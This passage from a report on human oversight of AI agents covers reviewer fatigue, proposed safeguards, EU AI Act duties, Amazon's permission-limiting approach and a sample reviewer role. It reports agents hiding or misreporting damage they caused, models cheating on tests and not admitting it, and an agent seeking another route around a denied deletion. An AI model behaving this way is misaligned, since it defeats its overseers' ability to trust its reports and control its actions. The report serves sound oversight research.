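The omission may be accidental or deliberate. In the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that showed how an agent reacted to damage it had done, the agent carried on as if nothing was wrong in 68 per cent of cases and gave a false account in 11 per cent. Asking the agent directly doesn't solve this. Most of the models that cheated in AISI's tests did not admit it afterwards, according to The Next Web.

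The text of a command can also mislead reviewers. Zhong and colleagues describe a developer who approves an ordinary instruction to build a program, without knowing that one of its components contains malicious code. During the build, that component reads the developer's private login key and changes their settings, but the approval prompt shows only the build instruction. The reviewer therefore needs the system the agent acts on to list what actually changed. The agent's summary can help them navigate that list, but they should open the summary only after deciding what they expect to see.

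A reviewer needs more than access to records. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) write in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a reviewer must know what the system can do, see its actions, control them, and intervene in time. They argue that users can't do all this alone, and that the companies that build and deploy agents share the responsibility.

### The fullest proposal for supporting reviewers

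Mitchell and colleagues give the most complete list of measures those companies could take for people who oversee agents. They argue, as Bainbridge did about process plants, that supervising an automated system erodes the abilities the job requires.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer's decline can also affect the agent. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can favour agents that produce such work, even if no developer intends it. The next reviewer's job then becomes harder. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer and trust AI models that agree with them too readily, but they don't demonstrate the full cycle in a working agent.

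Their inventory has six categories. The table compares each with the closest evidence.

| Category | Examples | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a judgement first; questions such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind | Borrowed from trials of AI advice, with mixed results |
| Decision design | Limits on what agents may do alone; reviewing related changes together | Partly tested on agents, by Yan and by Zhong and colleagues |
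| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, review times, audits | Planted errors tested on agent users as a measure, but not as a remedy |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; learning to notice one's own lapses | Unaided work borrowed from aviation; the rest only proposed |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation, sharing long tasks between people | Breaks and some rotation borrowed from simulators and laboratories |
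| Role design | Expert reviewers who gain nothing from approval | Expertise partly tested on agents' code; separation only proposed |

The researchers propose tracking whether reviewers still ask for evidence and whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. Such a change in style would be an early sign of the cycle they fear. No one has tested either idea. The researchers also mention "guardian agents", which would watch the reviewer and raise an alarm when oversight slips, though someone would then have to decide how far to trust the guardian.

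The clearest improvement in actual review of agents' code followed feedback. Programmers found more hidden defects after seeing their results on earlier tasks. Providing this feedback takes few resources, so a company could start with it.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their proposals:

- People will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.
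- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but a tired reviewer won't read them, and an explanation can itself act as an anchor.
- Better-aligned agents will make human oversight obsolete. They reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on people's approval can't fix a problem that tired approval helps to cause.

The third objection is stronger now than when they wrote. A model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs leaves reviewers much less to find than one that cheats in 62.8 per cent. At some point, the company would prevent more harm by spending the 4.8 salaries on better backups. A low cheating rate justifies giving reviewers fewer and more serious decisions, but it isn't enough to justify dropping review, because some tests don't count omissions as cheating and a rare bad action can still be disastrous.

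### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight mandatory for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, the makers of these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

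These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants. For high-risk AI built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the industry federation Leaseurope.

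These rules usually cover an agent that ranks job candidates, but not one that writes billing code. The Act sets no maximum workload or minimum catch rate. A recruiter could have a relevant degree, a training certificate and written authority to overrule the agent, and still have only two minutes for each candidate. A company that wants effective oversight therefore has to set the workload itself, and should keep the calculation as evidence.

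### Amazon's case against routine approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks people can't reliably review AI agents' actions at scale. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he says people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He compares them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but to fewer after weeks of false ones. He calls this normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice.

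Amazon's alternative starts by limiting the agents. It prohibits some destructive actions outright, sets maximum privileges for each agent, and generates narrower permissions for each task. Every agent has its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted for a particular employee. That employee remains responsible for what the agent does, even if no person approved the individual step. People still decide where to use an agent, give it suitable access, and answer for the result.

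The Next Web reports that Google's security agents handle routine work while people oversee them without approving every action. It also reports that IBM wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development, and warns that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering."

Brandwine argues from experience and an analogy but gives no catch rates, and Amazon sells services for running agents. However, Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, strongly supports the claim. Amazon is probably right about routine permission prompts.

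Its alternative, limiting permissions, also has gaps. Permissions can stop an agent from deleting a database but not from writing a billing function that ignores refunds, because writing billing code is the agent's job. Brandwine also says that an agent without permission to delete a database will look for another way to reach the same goal. In his experience, explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service worked much better, so reviewers should give the agent a reason when they refuse.

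Accountability without approval also raises the problem that Sterz and colleagues identified. It is fair to hold an employee responsible for giving an agent too much access, which they could have limited, but not for a step they couldn't have foreseen or stopped. Holding them responsible anyway may make them more careful about where they use agents, but it won't help them recognise a bad action.

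The disagreement is mostly about what to ask people. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject its plans far more often than its permission prompts. Some of those rejections will have been changes of mind, but the difference suggests that people still engage when the decision is substantial. A company can accept Amazon's limits on agents, stop asking people about routine commands, and keep human review for plans, finished work and irreversible actions.

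### A sample role description

This description is for a reviewer at the company that has 50 agents and sends 2 per cent of their actions to people. The numbers come from the staffing calculation and should change to match the company's own measurements.

| Part of the job | What the description specifies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Candidates know the work that the agents do. They judge a sample of sound and faulty agent output, and no personality test decides the result. | Knowledge partly tested on agents' code; work samples borrowed from airport screening |
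| Authority | The reviewer can refuse any action, pause a group of agents and reduce their access. One sentence of explanation is enough, and the agent receives it too. Whoever wants the work approved stays out of the decision. | Borrowed from studies of obedience and hotline staff; explanations to agents rest on Amazon's experience |
| Incentives | Pay does not depend on the number of approvals or on speed. A manager discusses a random sample of approvals and refusals with the reviewer each month. | Borrowed from experiments on accountability; separating roles is only proposed |
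| Workload | At most 33 reviews in an eight-hour shift, with a few minutes' pause every hour. If the queue grows, the agents wait. | Breaks borrowed from vigilance research; the limit is only proposed |
| Records | The reviewer sees what changed, the test output and the full log before the agent's summary. They write down what the result should be before opening the work. | Need for records supported by tests of agents; this way of judging first is only proposed |
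| Practice | About 80 minutes a shift for work without AI, starting with unfamiliar faults and with feedback on the answers. | Borrowed from aviation; the amount is a guess |
| Rotation | Reviewers change over when an agent finishes a stage, and pass on a list of its usual errors. They don't change in the middle of a review. | Only proposed |
| Testing | About one review in 50 contains a planted error, and a colleague checks every refusal. Reviewers see their own scores and managers see the team's. Nobody loses the job over fewer than 100 planted errors, which take about 150 working days to collect. | Measurement tested on agent users and at airports; benefit to detection borrowed from laboratories |
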